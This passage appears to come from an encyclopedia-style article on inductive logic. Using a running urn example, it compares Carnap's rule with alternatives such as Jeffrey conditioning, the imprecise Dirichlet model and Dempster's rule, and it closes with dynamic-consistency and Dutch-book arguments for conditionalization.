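The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed a remedy in 1932. He gave the law some probability of its own and distributed the rest as Laplace had done. If the law starts with probability 1/2, then after n favourable instances it has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the next instance is favourable with probability (n + 1)(n + 3)/(n + 2)². After ten favourable instances, the chance of an exception on the next trial is 1/12 on Laplace's rule and 1/144 on Haldane's. Wagenmakers and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the next eleven instances will all be favourable, which are 1/2 on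 Laplace's rule and 23/24 on Haldane's.

Ben can apply the idea to his three colours by giving a probability of 1/6 to each of "all blue", "all green" and "all red", and the remaining 1/2 to his old prior. The old prior gives six blue balls in a row a probability of 1/28, while "all blue" gives them 1. After six blue balls, his probability for "all blue" is 28/31, or 0.90, and his probability of blue on the next draw is 0.98, compared with 0.78 under Carnap's rule. If the seventh ball is green, "all blue" is refuted and he returns to Carnap's rule, which gives blue a probability of 0.7 on the next draw.

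Zabell shows that changing the postulate just enough to remove the problem yields a family of rules that differ from Carnap's only in this respect. In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Theo Kuipers went further by letting the predictive probability depend also on the number of kinds seen so far, so that "only blue and green will ever occur" can have positive probability as well. An engineering paper, *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes systems of this type as having two layers, a distribution over which kinds can occur and a Dirichlet prior over the frequencies of those that can. The extra layer makes no difference for Ben's actual sample, which contains all three colours, so the probability of blue is still 5/9.

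*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) objects that the probability given to the law is arbitrary and cannot be inferred from data. The same is true of λ, and giving the law a prior of zero is also a choice. It is the more drastic choice, because later evidence can correct any positive prior but can never correct zero. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, also gives laws a positive probability, but does so by revising the inductive method itself as uniform evidence comes in.

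### Kinds that resemble one another

Now let the three kinds be light red, dark red and blue. Drawing a dark red ball might well suggest that the owner likes red, and so make light red more probable. Carnap's rule cannot reflect this, because the sufficientness postulate makes the probability of light red depend only on how many balls have been drawn and how many of them were light red. A dark red ball therefore lowers that probability by as much as a blue one would.

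In his Basic System, Carnap addressed the problem by adding parameters for how similar two attributes are, based on their distance in the space of attributes. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a simpler method in 1993, and Roberto Festa developed it further. It mixes several of Carnap's rules, keeping exchangeability but dropping the sufficientness postulate.

Suppose Ben thinks the owner is equally likely to prefer reds or blue. If the owner prefers reds, Ben's priors for light red, dark red and blue are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the owner prefers blue, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. He uses λ = 10 in both cases. His initial probability for light red is 0.25. A dark red ball is four times as likely if the owner prefers reds, so seeing one raises his credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, and his probability for light red rises to 0.31. Applying Carnap's rule once, with the same prior and the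 same λ, would have lowered it to 0.23.

In this approach the influence of similar kinds fades as the sample grows, and the probabilities approach the observed frequencies. That seems right for an urn whose contents don't change. Huttegger is interested in cases where the dependence persists, and separates the outcome of an observation from the type of thing observed. In an urn version, colours are the outcomes and two urns are the types. The probability of colour i on the next draw from urn 1 is

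(n_i1 + βn_i2 + α_i1)/(N₁ + βN₂ + Σα_i1),

where n_i1 and n_i2 are the numbers of draws of that colour from each urn, N₁ and N₂ are the totals, and the α terms do the work of λγ_i. The number β measures how much a draw from urn 2 counts as evidence about urn 1. If six draws from a second urn gave one blue ball, four green and one red, and β is 0.5, Ben's probability for blue in his own urn falls from 5/9 to 5.5/12, or 0.46.

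Huttegger derives the formula from weakened versions of Johnson's assumptions. The probability for one urn may now depend on the counts from both, and only some exchanges within the same urn must leave probabilities unchanged. Having such a derivation is an advantage over several earlier systems for similarity, whose underlying assumptions nobody has identified. However, draws from the second urn continue to affect the probability for the first, no matter how many draws Ben has made. If the first urn is two thirds blue, the second is one sixth blue, and Ben draws equally often from both, his probability for blue in the first urn approaches 0.5 instead of two thirds, which is a mistake for ordinary urns. Huttegger has in mind cases such as medical trials on men and women, where changing conditions may keep affecting both groups together. Even there, the derivation excludes trials in which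 the choice of the next patient or treatment carries information about the outcome.

### When the order matters

If the owner stops shaking the urn, a ball just returned may lie on top and come out again. Exchangeability then fails, because a run of blue balls is different evidence from the same number of blue balls scattered through the sample. A weaker assumption, Markov exchangeability, requires equal probabilities only for sequences that begin with the same kind and have the same number of each transition, such as blue followed by green.

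One can then apply Carnap's rule separately to the draws that follow each colour. Take two samples with Ben's counts, both ending in blue:

- red, green, blue, blue, blue, blue
- blue, green, blue, red, blue, blue

In the top sample, a blue ball was followed by another draw three times, and that draw was blue each time. With λ = 3, the probability of blue on the seventh draw is (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 0.67. In the bottom sample, blue was followed once by each colour, so the probability is (1 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 0.33. Carnap's original rule gives 0.56 for both samples.

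Zabell listed a version of Johnson's theorem for such sequences as an open problem in 1984. *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) reports that researchers have since proposed a suitable postulate for sequences that keep returning to the same states. The method learns more slowly because Ben now needs nine counts instead of three. It also uses only the previous draw to predict the next, so it would miss a pattern that repeats every third draw.

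### Kinds not foreseen

Carnap's rule needs a complete list of kinds in advance. If the seventh ball is orange, Ben has no probability for it. He could add a category "other", but he would still have to divide it once unexpected colours appeared.

The Dirichlet process generalizes the Dirichlet prior to an unlimited number of kinds. In its simplest form, a kind that has occurred n_i times has probability n_i/(n + λ), and the probability of a new kind is λ/(n + λ). With λ = 1, Ben's six draws would give blue a probability of 4/7 and an unseen colour 1/7. *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* describes the process as the only exchangeable prior whose predictions average the initial distribution and the observed one. It is therefore the natural extension of Carnap's idea. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) extends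 Johnson's postulate to this setting.

Because of the postulate, however, six draws in six different colours give the same probability of a new colour (1/7) as six draws all in blue, though the varied sample is clearly better evidence that more colours are to come. Good had similarly objected that Johnson's postulate ignores how many kinds have occurred once, how many twice, and so on. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Camerlenghi and Favaro (2021), in *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models*, review postulates for a broader class of models that covers species sampling.

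The postulate may also be problematic when the list of kinds is complete. The mathematician J. B. Paris found that adding it to the requirement to treat all kinds equally produces new equalities and independencies between probabilities, which he calls "somewhat inexplicable". This objection is weaker than those from laws and similarity, because people rarely have intuitions about such equalities, but it suggests that the postulate implies more than Johnson's simple wording conveys.

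### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about later emeralds.

Call a ball from the urn "bled" if it is blue and among the first six drawn, or red and drawn later. Four of Ben's six balls were blue, and so bled. If he applies Carnap's rule to the three kinds "bled", "green" and "other", he gets a probability of 5/9 that the seventh ball will be bled. A bled ball on that draw would be red, but the same rule applied to the ordinary colours gives red a probability of 2/9.

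Ben cannot hold both views, because a sequence that is exchangeable in terms of blue and red is not exchangeable in terms of bled unless he gives the two colours a special symmetry. A person therefore has to decide which descriptions to treat as exchangeable, because the formula does not determine this. Carnap accepted this point and distinguished purely descriptive terms such as "blue" from mixed terms such as "grue", which also refer to a time or place. He considered the choice of a language for inductive reasoning an important problem in its own right.

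In *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, Groves (2015) rejects the complaint that Carnap's systems cannot express the assumption that blue is a better guide to the future than bled. Groves accepts the separate complaint that the systems cannot show this assumption to be justified, but adds that nobody else has managed it either and that Carnap never tried. In the urn, at least, Ben has an ordinary reason for preferring blue, because drawing a seventh ball would not change the colour of the balls.

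Giving laws positive probability does not remove the difficulty. "All draws are blue" and "the first six are blue and all later ones red" both entail that the first six balls are blue, so conditionalizing on those draws multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) recall in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that the philosopher Karl Popper called this result "shattering", and they develop a non-probabilistic alternative partly in response. They adapt an example of his with two hypotheses: all swans are white, or all swans are black except those in the city of Raleigh, which are white. No number of white swans seen in Raleigh can change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. But that seems right, since the hypotheses agree about Raleigh. A single swan seen elsewhere would refute one of them,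 just as the seventh ball would refute one of the two laws about the urn.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no inductive method can be universal. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a computable method eventually recognizes every computable pattern in sequences with two kinds of result. We can construct a sequence by computing the method's probabilities at each step and choosing a next result to which it gives at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it, which contradicts the supposition.

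For Laplace's rule, this construction can produce a sequence that alternates between blue and not blue. Before the first draw, both kinds have probability 1/2, so the first ball can be blue. The rule then gives blue 2/3, so the next ball is not blue. That brings both probabilities back to 1/2, and the same two steps can repeat forever. Anyone watching would soon see the pattern, but the rule uses only the number of balls of each kind and never gives the actual result a probability above 1/2.

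Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion that the acceptance of hypotheses may depend on which ones scientists have proposed. Sterkenburg (2018), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offered a related defence that treats Carnap's functions as products of a general Bayesian framework for building particular methods, so nobody has to claim that any one of them works everywhere. Sterkenburg also examines the most ambitious attempt at a universal method, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors learns every computable pattern, but the mixture is not computable, and Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt to find a method that is both universal and computable fails.

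The obstacle gets larger when the hypotheses involve mathematics. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic, which many scientific hypotheses need. If every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and every falsehood 0, a definition of the probability function within arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists. Weaker assumptions, based on what one can prove, allow definable probabilities, but these are still not computable.

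## Other rules for learning from evidence

Most repairs to Carnap's rule change the prior and keep conditionalization. Ben must therefore still remember every draw, be certain of each colour and start from exact probabilities. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several other rules for when he can't do all three.

### A fixed starting function

Ben can reach his credence for the eighth ball in two ways. He can conditionalize step by step, starting each time from his latest credences. Or he can keep the probability function he had before the first draw and apply it to everything he now knows, as Carnap intended. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, calls such a starting function an ur-prior. If up is the ur-prior and E is all the evidence a person has at the time, the person's credence in any proposition H should be

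cr(H) = up(H | E).

As long as Ben makes no mistakes and forgets nothing, both methods give the same result, because conditionalizing on one ball and then on another is the same as conditionalizing on both at once. The results differ when he forgets. Suppose he sees a blue seventh ball, so that he is certain of its colour and has a credence of 0.6 that the eighth will be blue. A week later he remembers the first six colours and knows that there was a seventh draw, but he has forgotten its colour. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it requires him to stay certain that the seventh ball was blue and to keep 0.6 for the eighth. If he instead applies his starting function to the six draws he remembers, he gets a credence of 5/9 in blue for both the seventh ball and the eighth.

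The lower figure seems right. *Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos 1989) describes a similar case, in which someone eats spaghetti about one evening in ten. On an evening when they eat it, they are almost certain that they did. A year later, when they have forgotten the meal, the sensible credence that they ate spaghetti that evening is 0.1. But Ben must check that he has no other clue to the colour he has forgotten. If he remembers that his credence afterwards was 0.6, he can infer that the ball was blue, because green or red would have left him at 0.5.

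One reply is that conditionalization describes an ideal reasoner, who never forgets. Meacham also reports a bolder reply, which he and Wolfgang Schwarz have both defended. They argue that certainty about a forgotten result seems absurd only to people who think credences should depend on present evidence alone, and that these people have already rejected any rule that ties present credences to past ones. This reply is consistent, but it leaves Ben certain of something he no longer has grounds for.

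A fixed starting function also makes it possible to correct mistakes. Suppose that after six draws Ben leaves the green ball out of his calculation and arrives at a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 0.63, that the next ball is blue. When the seventh ball is blue, stepwise conditionalization takes him from 0.63 to 0.67, and the mistake stays in his credences permanently. If he instead conditionalizes his starting function on all seven draws, he gets 0.6, whatever he believed in between.

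However, the function has to cover everything Ben might observe. If it assigned no probability to orange, he cannot get a probability from it when an orange ball appears. He could treat the omission as an error and correct the function. Meacham considers another option, which is to let new ideas change the ur-prior, but then it is no longer fixed.

### A ball seen in poor light

Suppose the light is poor when the seventh ball comes out. Ben can see that it isn't red, but he is only 0.7 confident that it is blue and 0.3 confident that it is green. Conditionalization requires a proposition he is now certain of, but "the ball is blue or green" leaves out most of what he saw.

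Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that often nobody could describe the experience in enough detail for the description to serve as the evidence, and remarks that "the senses are not telegraph lines". He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that the actor on a recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener is 0.9 confident that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but few listeners could say what they were.

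Jeffrey's rule therefore starts from the changed credences themselves. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be exclusive possibilities that cover every case, let p be the person's old credences and q the new ones. Then

q(H) = q(E₁) × p(H | E₁) + q(E₂) × p(H | E₂) + …

Ben's credence that the eighth ball will be blue is 0.6 if the seventh was blue and 0.5 if it was green. So his new credence in blue is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.23 for green and 0.2 for red. Meacham (2015) shows in *Understanding Conditionalization* that ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one possibility gets a credence of 1 and the others get 0.

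Carnap's rule works with whole observations, but here Ben could get the same answer by counting the seventh ball as 0.7 of a blue one and 0.3 of a green one, since (4.7 + 1)/(7 + 3) is also 0.57. This shortcut fails at the next step. If the eighth ball is clearly blue, that is slight evidence that the seventh was too, and raises Ben's credence in this from 0.7 to 0.74. His credence in blue on the ninth draw is then 0.612, whereas fractional counts would give 0.609.

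The 0.7 is Ben's credence after the glimpse, so it already includes what he believed before. He had thought blue 2.5 times as probable as green, and now thinks it about 2.3 times as probable, so the glimpse ruled out red and slightly favoured green over blue. If he had meant that a blue ball was 7/3 times as likely as a green one to look the way this ball did, he should have multiplied 7/3 by his old ratio of 2.5, which would have given blue a credence of 0.85 on the seventh draw and 0.59 on the eighth.

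The rule is correct only if the experience leaves the conditional credences p(H | E₁), p(H | E₂) and so on unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Rigidity fails if Ben also glimpsed the owner picking the ball on purpose, since he could then no longer use 0.6 for the blue case. Jeffrey adds that rigidity holds trivially if a person divides the possibilities as finely as possible, but then every credence is an input, leaving nothing for the rule to calculate.

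The more serious gap is that the rule does not determine whether its inputs are reasonable, such as the 0.7 assigned after the glimpse. Someone who jumped to 0.99 after the same glimpse could apply the formula just as correctly.

### Different ways of learning the same thing

Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that even when a person learns a statement with certainty, the right update can depend on what they have gathered about how it is true. For example, "at least one of two coins landed heads" can be true because of one coin, the other or both. Philosophers call the facts that can make a statement true its truthmakers.

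In an urn version, the owner draws the seventh and eighth balls out of Ben's sight and writes each colour on a card. Suppose Ben asks whether "blue" is written on at least one card, and the owner says yes. In the table of Ben's credences for these two draws, at least one ball is blue in 70 of the 90 parts, and both are blue in 30. His credence that both are blue is now 30/70, or 0.43. Suppose instead that Ben turns over one card at random, reads "blue" and doesn't know which draw it records. He again knows that at least one ball was blue, but his credence that both were should be 0.6.

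Yablo's rule, which he calls active conditioning, distributes credence over what the observation may have revealed. If O is the observation and t stands for everything it revealed that bears on the statement's truth,

new credence in H = sum over t of [new credence that O revealed t] × [old credence in H, given that O revealed t].

When the card is chosen at random, Ben has a credence of 0.5 that the observation revealed the seventh ball to be blue and 0.5 that it revealed the eighth to be blue. In either case his credence that the other ball was also blue is 0.6, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. His credence in blue on the ninth draw is also 0.6, compared with 0.58 if the owner just answered his question.

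This case alone is no reason to give up conditionalization. When Ben turned over a card, he learned that a card picked at random says "blue", which is more than "at least one card says blue". If he conditionalizes on everything he learned, he too gets 0.6. Yablo anticipates this reply and objects that in real life a full description of how we learned something would be too complex for anyone to have prior probabilities about it. But in this case the description is short, because there are only two cards.

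The philosopher Stephan Krämer gives a harder case. A doctor tells a patient that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is logically equivalent to "sprained". Before the visit, the patient thought a sprain and a break were independent and gave each a probability of 0.5, so conditionalizing on the logical content leaves the probability of a break at 0.5. On Yablo's rule, the examination may have revealed just the sprain or both injuries. If the patient gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, the probability of a break becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

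Here the rule does depart from Carnap, for whom logically equivalent evidence always has the same effect. But the patient could also conditionalize on the doctor's having chosen those words. Since doctors rarely mention fractures for no reason, that would raise the probability of a break too. Yablo acknowledges that his opponents could make this reply. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the patient finds it easier to judge how doctors talk or what this doctor found. The figure of 0.75 also assumes that a break remains as probable as before if the examination revealed only a sprain, but it would be less probable if the examination was thorough.

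### An interval instead of a number

Ben's starting point of 1/3 for each colour expresses his ignorance, but it is still a definite opinion, and it depends on how he divides the colours. Walley (1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for cases in which a person has no prior information at all, perhaps not even a list of the possible colours. The model keeps λ fixed but uses every possible set of priors γ_i at once. The result is a range of probabilities, from

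n_i/(n + λ) to (n_i + λ)/(n + λ).

At the lower end of the interval, all λ imaginary prior observations are of kinds other than i, and at the upper end they are all of kind i. With λ = 2, blue gets 4/8 to 6/8, or 0.5 to 0.75, after Ben's six draws. Green and red each get 0.125 to 0.375. Ann's 0.67 and Ben's 0.56 both lie within the interval for blue.

Before the first draw, every colour has the uninformative interval from 0 to 1. The interval's width after n draws is λ/(n + λ), so it takes λ draws to halve the initial width. After sixty draws, forty of them blue, the interval for blue is 0.645–0.677. If Ben now distinguishes light red from dark red, the interval for blue stays the same, because the formula does not depend on the number of kinds. Under Carnap's original rule with λ = k, the same distinction lowered the probability of blue from 5/9 to 5/10.

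Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives another reason for using intervals. Suppose there are only two kinds, with equal priors. A single-prior rule gives each kind a probability of 1/2 both before any observations and after a hundred of each, although a person knows far more by then. With λ = 2, each kind's interval narrows from 0–1 to 0.495–0.505.

The disadvantage is that the model doesn't always determine how Ben should bet. Bernard interprets the two ends of the interval as betting rates, so Ben should buy a £1 bet on blue below 50p and sell it above 75p, with no recommendation in between. A smaller λ narrows the interval, and Bernard suggests a value of 1 or 2. But Ben's own probability of 0.56 is just below the interval for λ = 1, which runs from 0.57 to 0.71, so the choice of λ still matters in small samples.

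Another problem arises when Ben might misread colours. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, prove that if every colour could be mistaken for every other, the interval for each colour stays at 0 to 1, however small the chance of error and however many balls Ben draws. This happens because the set of priors includes some that assign a probability close to 1 to the urn being all green. Under such a prior, even a thousand balls that look blue are more likely to be misread green ones.

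Only very extreme priors have this effect. In one of their examples, with two kinds, a 20% chance of error and counts of 12 and 23, nearly all priors give the rarer kind a probability of about 0.34. Its probability rises sharply towards 1 only when its prior is within about 0.00001 of 1. Ben could exclude such priors, since he has no reason to be that sure of anything about the urn. But he would then have some prior opinions after all, and the results could again depend on how he divides the colours.

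### Combining reports

Dempster's rule also distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. It comes from the statistician Arthur Dempster, but Smets points out that Dempster's early work was not meant to model anyone's beliefs. Glenn Shafer used the mathematics to model beliefs in a 1976 book.

Suppose a friend has seen the seventh ball and tells Ben that it is blue. Ben thinks the probability that the friend is reliable is 0.6. If the friend is reliable, the ball is blue, and if not, the report is no evidence about the colour. Ben therefore assigns 0.6 to "blue" and the remaining 0.4 to "blue, green or red". The report supports "blue" to degree 0.6 and "not blue" to degree 0. Unlike probabilities, these two degrees need not add up to 1, because the remaining 0.4 supports neither.

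To combine two independent sources, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares they assign to sets of possibilities. The combined share of a set A is

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C that overlap in exactly A]/(1 − K),

where K is the sum of the products for sets that have nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K removes the contradictory combinations.

If a second friend with the same reliability also says blue, blue lacks support only if both are unreliable, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two reports together therefore support blue to degree 0.84. A third agreeing report raises this to 0.936, five agreeing reports give about 0.99, and the support approaches 1 as more are added. If the second friend says green instead, they cannot both be reliable, so K is 0.36. The rule then gives blue and green 0.375 each and leaves 0.25 uncommitted.

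Carnap's rule handles repeated evidence differently. If Ben keeps drawing from an urn and 60% of the balls are blue, his probability for blue on the next draw approaches 0.6. As reports of strength 0.6 accumulate, support approaches 1. Both results are right for their purposes, because the friends are all talking about one ball, while each draw concerns a different one. If Ben mistakenly treated every batch of draws with 60% blue as a separate report that the next ball will be blue, then after five batches he would be almost certain of blue, even though only 60% of the balls are blue.

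The rule also depends heavily on the sources being independent. If the second friend is only repeating what the first one said, support should stay at 0.6, and five people passing on a single rumour do not justify support of 0.99.

Ben can use Dempster's rule to combine a report with his own credences by treating those credences as another source. If his credence in blue is 5/9, one report of blue raises it to 0.76. Conditionalization would give the same figure if he assumed that an unreliable friend says "blue" whatever the colour. If he assumed instead that an unreliable friend names one of the three colours at random, it would give 0.87. So in this case Dempster's rule is equivalent to conditionalization under the first assumption, which Ben may have no reason to accept.

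Degrees of support seem most useful when somebody has to justify a conclusion. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) distinguishes the balance of evidence, which probabilities express, from its weight, which degrees of support express. Curley therefore asked people to judge one to three pieces of evidence in imaginary legal cases. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) extends the approach to samples with several kinds of outcome.

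### Comparisons without numbers

Ben might have no numerical credences and only be more confident of blue than of green. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, proposes comparative conditionalization for such judgments. Under this rule, a person who learns e should then be at least as confident in q as in p if and only if they were at least as confident in "e and q" as in "e and p" before learning e.

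Suppose that before the seventh draw Ben thought two blues in a row were more probable than blue followed by green. If the seventh ball is blue, he should be more confident of blue than of green on the eighth draw. If he had no opinion about how the two sequences compare, the rule doesn't require him to form one.

Eva derives comparative conditionalization from a principle about relevance. If p and q each entail e, learning only e gives no reason to change how p and q compare. For example, learning that Alice is in Cornwall does not affect whether she is more likely to be in Falmouth or Redruth, since both towns are in Cornwall. Eva proves that, given weak assumptions about consistent comparisons, comparative conditionalization is the only rule that always satisfies this principle.

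The corresponding argument for numerical conditionalization needs further assumptions. Suppose, using Eva's figures, that a ball is blue with probability 1/2, green with probability 1/3 and red with probability 1/6. On learning that it isn't blue, conditionalization keeps green twice as probable as red, at 2/3 and 1/3. Raising both probabilities by 1/4 also avoids favouring either colour, but gives 7/12 and 5/12. Green remains more probable than red either way, so both results satisfy the comparative rule.

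However, equal increases have their own defect. If we divide green into light and dark green, each with probability 1/6, three possibilities remain and each gains 1/6. Green then ends up at 2/3 instead of 7/12, merely because we described it more finely. Preserving the ratios gives 2/3 in both cases. This is a good reason to prefer conditionalization, though the reason goes beyond the principle about relevance.

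Comparisons of the three colours also cannot show how fast a person learns. After six draws, Ann and Ben both rank blue first and green level with red, although their probabilities for blue differ by eleven percentage points. To express this difference, they would have to compare blue with other events, such as a die landing on four or less. Ann considers that result as probable as blue, and Ben considers it more probable. The rule also applies only to evidence that a person is certain of, so it doesn't cover the ball seen in poor light.

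### Doubts about any single rule

Bacchus and colleagues argue that no such rule can be binding in all circumstances, because people also learn how much weight their evidence deserves. In one of their examples, two equally good runners are about to race. An observer expects a tie and gives each runner the same tiny chance of winning. The observer knows that the second runner badly needs to win but considers motivation a poor guide to results. The observer then learns that one of them won, but not which. Conditionalization gives each runner a 1/2 chance of having won. But the observer may reasonably think this surprising result shows that motivation matters more than expected, and so think the second runner more likely to have won.

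A defender of conditionalization can say that anyone who would react this way already thought the second runner more likely to have won, given that there was a winner, so the equal chances misdescribed the observer's earlier credences. Bacchus and colleagues reply that one can rescue conditionalization from any example by adjusting the earlier credences afterwards. This reply has some force, since a rule that fits every change of mind gives no guidance. But the reply applies only to people whose earlier credences were vague. If the observer had thought the matter through and settled on equal chances, it is less clear why the news should favour either runner.

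For a stronger case, suppose that the twelve draws from the urn after Ben's first six alternate perfectly between blue and green and end with green. He now has ten blue balls, seven green and one red, and Carnap's rule gives blue 11/21, or 0.52, on the next draw. Anyone watching would be far more confident of blue. Ben's starting function does not depend on the order of the draws, so he cannot reach that confidence by conditionalizing and has to replace the function. A more careful reasoner might have given alternation some probability from the start, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can allow for every computable pattern.

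Bacchus and colleagues also find a precedent in Carnap, who suggested in 1952 that one might set λ to the square root of the sample size. If Ben does this, his probability for blue after six draws is 0.570. A blue seventh ball raises it to 0.610, whereas conditionalizing would raise it to 0.616. They call this freedom to depart from conditionalization "sensible flexibility". The example weakly supports their view, because this λ depends only on the number of draws. Ben could work out all its future values before seeing any balls, so he isn't learning anything about the weight of his evidence. Changing λ this way also makes his probabilities depend on the order of the draws, although he has no reason to think the order matters.

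Their objection is more convincing for people who start from incoherent credences. Cara's credences for the three colours add up to 1.11, and conditional probabilities, as usually defined, exist only for coherent credences. She therefore cannot use conditionalization, and has to correct her credences by some other means before she can update them.

The table summarizes what each rule requires and what it gives in the urn examples.

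| Rule | Input | Output | Result for the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's rule | Counts of each kind, priors and λ | A probability | Blue 0.56 after six draws |
| Stepwise conditionalization | Current credences and a new proposition held with certainty | New credences | Blue 0.6 after a blue seventh ball, even if Ben later forgets its colour |
| Fixed starting function | The starting function and all present evidence | New credences | Blue 0.6 after a blue seventh ball, 0.56 if Ben forgets its colour |
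| Jeffrey's rule | Current credences and new credences in exclusive possibilities | New credences | Blue 0.57 after a seventh ball seen in poor light |
| Active conditioning | Current credences, a statement and credences about what the observation revealed | New credences | Two blues 0.6 after one card turned over at random, 0.43 after the owner's answer |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | Counts and λ, without priors | An interval | Blue 0.5 to 0.75 after six draws, with λ = 2 |
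| Dempster's rule | Degrees of support from independent sources | Combined degrees of support | Support of 0.84 for a blue seventh ball after two reports of strength 0.6 |
| Comparative conditionalization | A ranking of propositions and a new proposition held with certainty | A new ranking | Blue ahead of green on the eighth draw after a blue seventh ball |

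## Why a rational agent would conditionalize

Before the first draw, with λ = 3, Ben's credence that the first ball will be blue is 1/3, and his credence that the first two will both be blue is 1/6. If the first ball is blue, conditionalizing raises his credence that the second will be blue to 1/6 ÷ 1/3, or 1/2. Ed starts with the same credences, but if the first ball is blue, he plans to raise his credence in blue on the second draw only to 0.4, with 0.3 each for green and red. If the first ball is green or red, he plans to lower his credence in blue to 1/4, as Ben does.

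Ed breaks none of the laws of probability, because those laws apply only to credences held at the same time, and his present and planned credences each obey them. Philosophers and economists have nevertheless given four main arguments that he is making a mistake. They appeal to the consistency of plans, to bets, to accuracy and to the value of evidence.

### Plans and later choices

Suppose someone will offer both men a bet, but only if the first ball is blue. The bet costs 45p and pays £1 if the second ball is blue too. For now, let their utilities equal the pounds they gain or lose. Before the first draw, each can calculate the value of planning to accept. They would collect £1 with probability 1/6 and pay 45p with probability 1/3, an expected gain of 1/60 of a pound, or about 1.7p. So both prefer the plan of accepting to the plan of refusing. When the first ball comes out blue, Ben values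 the bet at 50p and buys it. Ed now values it at 40p and refuses, although his plan already allowed for the first ball being blue.

The general case takes only a few lines. Let E be the evidence, H the proposition bet on and p the price of the bet. Before the evidence arrives, the plan of buying if E turns out true is worth

Cr(E and H) − p × Cr(E) = Cr(E) × [Cr(H | E) − p],

which is positive when p is below Cr(H | E). After learning E, a person whose new credence in H is q buys when p is below q. The earlier preference and the later choice agree at every price only if q equals Cr(H | E), which is what conditionalization prescribes. Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency.

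The same reasoning applies to choices other than bets. The expected utility of a plan is a sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence, and what Ben does after a blue ball has no effect on the terms for green and red. So the best plan is to choose, for each piece of evidence, the act with the highest expected utility conditional on it. The statistician L. J. Savage gave an early version of this argument in 1954. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, describe a stronger result that Peter Brown published in 1976. The result is that planning to conditionalize maximizes expected utility by the person's present credences, whatever the options, and that every other plan has strictly lower expected utility for some set of options. The economists Peter Hammond, in 1988, and Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, in 1993, derived Bayesian updating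 from a basic requirement of consistency across a series of choices.

Ed could try to restore consistency by making himself buy the bet at 45p, as he had planned, while keeping his credence at 0.4. But then his credence would no longer guide his choice, and anyone who inferred it from his behaviour would conclude that it was 0.5.

### The bets of Lewis and Teller

So far Ed has only missed an expected gain. The philosopher David Lewis found a way to make him lose money for certain, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. The argument requires a bookmaker who knows Ed's plan but knows no more about the urn than Ed does. Before the first draw, the bookmaker sells Ed three bets at prices that are fair by Ed's own credences.

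| Bet | Pays, in pounds | Ed's credence | Price, in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls are blue | 1 | 1/6 | 5/30 |
| The first ball is not blue | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10/30 |
| The first ball is blue | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/30 |

Ed pays 16/30 in all. If the first ball is not blue, he collects only 15/30, from the bet on that result, so he loses 1/30. If the first ball is blue, he collects 3/30, and his bet on two blues is still open. Since his credence in blue on the second draw is now 0.4, he is willing to sell that bet back for 40p, or 12/30. Selling it brings his total to 15/30, so he again loses 1/30, about 3p, whatever the colour of the second ball.

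The top two bets amount to one bet on the second ball at 50p, with a refund if the first ball is not blue. Ed buys this bet for 50p and, if the first ball is blue, sells it for 40p. The small third bet spreads that 10p loss evenly over all the results. If he had planned to move to 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of the two larger bets and made the same profit.

If Ben conditionalizes, nobody can offer him a collection of bets that he considers fair but that together lose money in every case. Any bet he will later consider fair is also worth zero by his present credences, and so is any collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every case would be worth less than zero.

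The argument adds gains and losses made at different times, so it assumes constant marginal utility, which is harmless when the stakes are a few pence. A more common objection is that Ed can see what the bookmaker is planning and refuse the early bets. But he would then be turning down bets he considers fair, solely because of what he expects to do later. He would also still be putting two prices on the same bet, which is the inconsistency that the bookmaker exposes.

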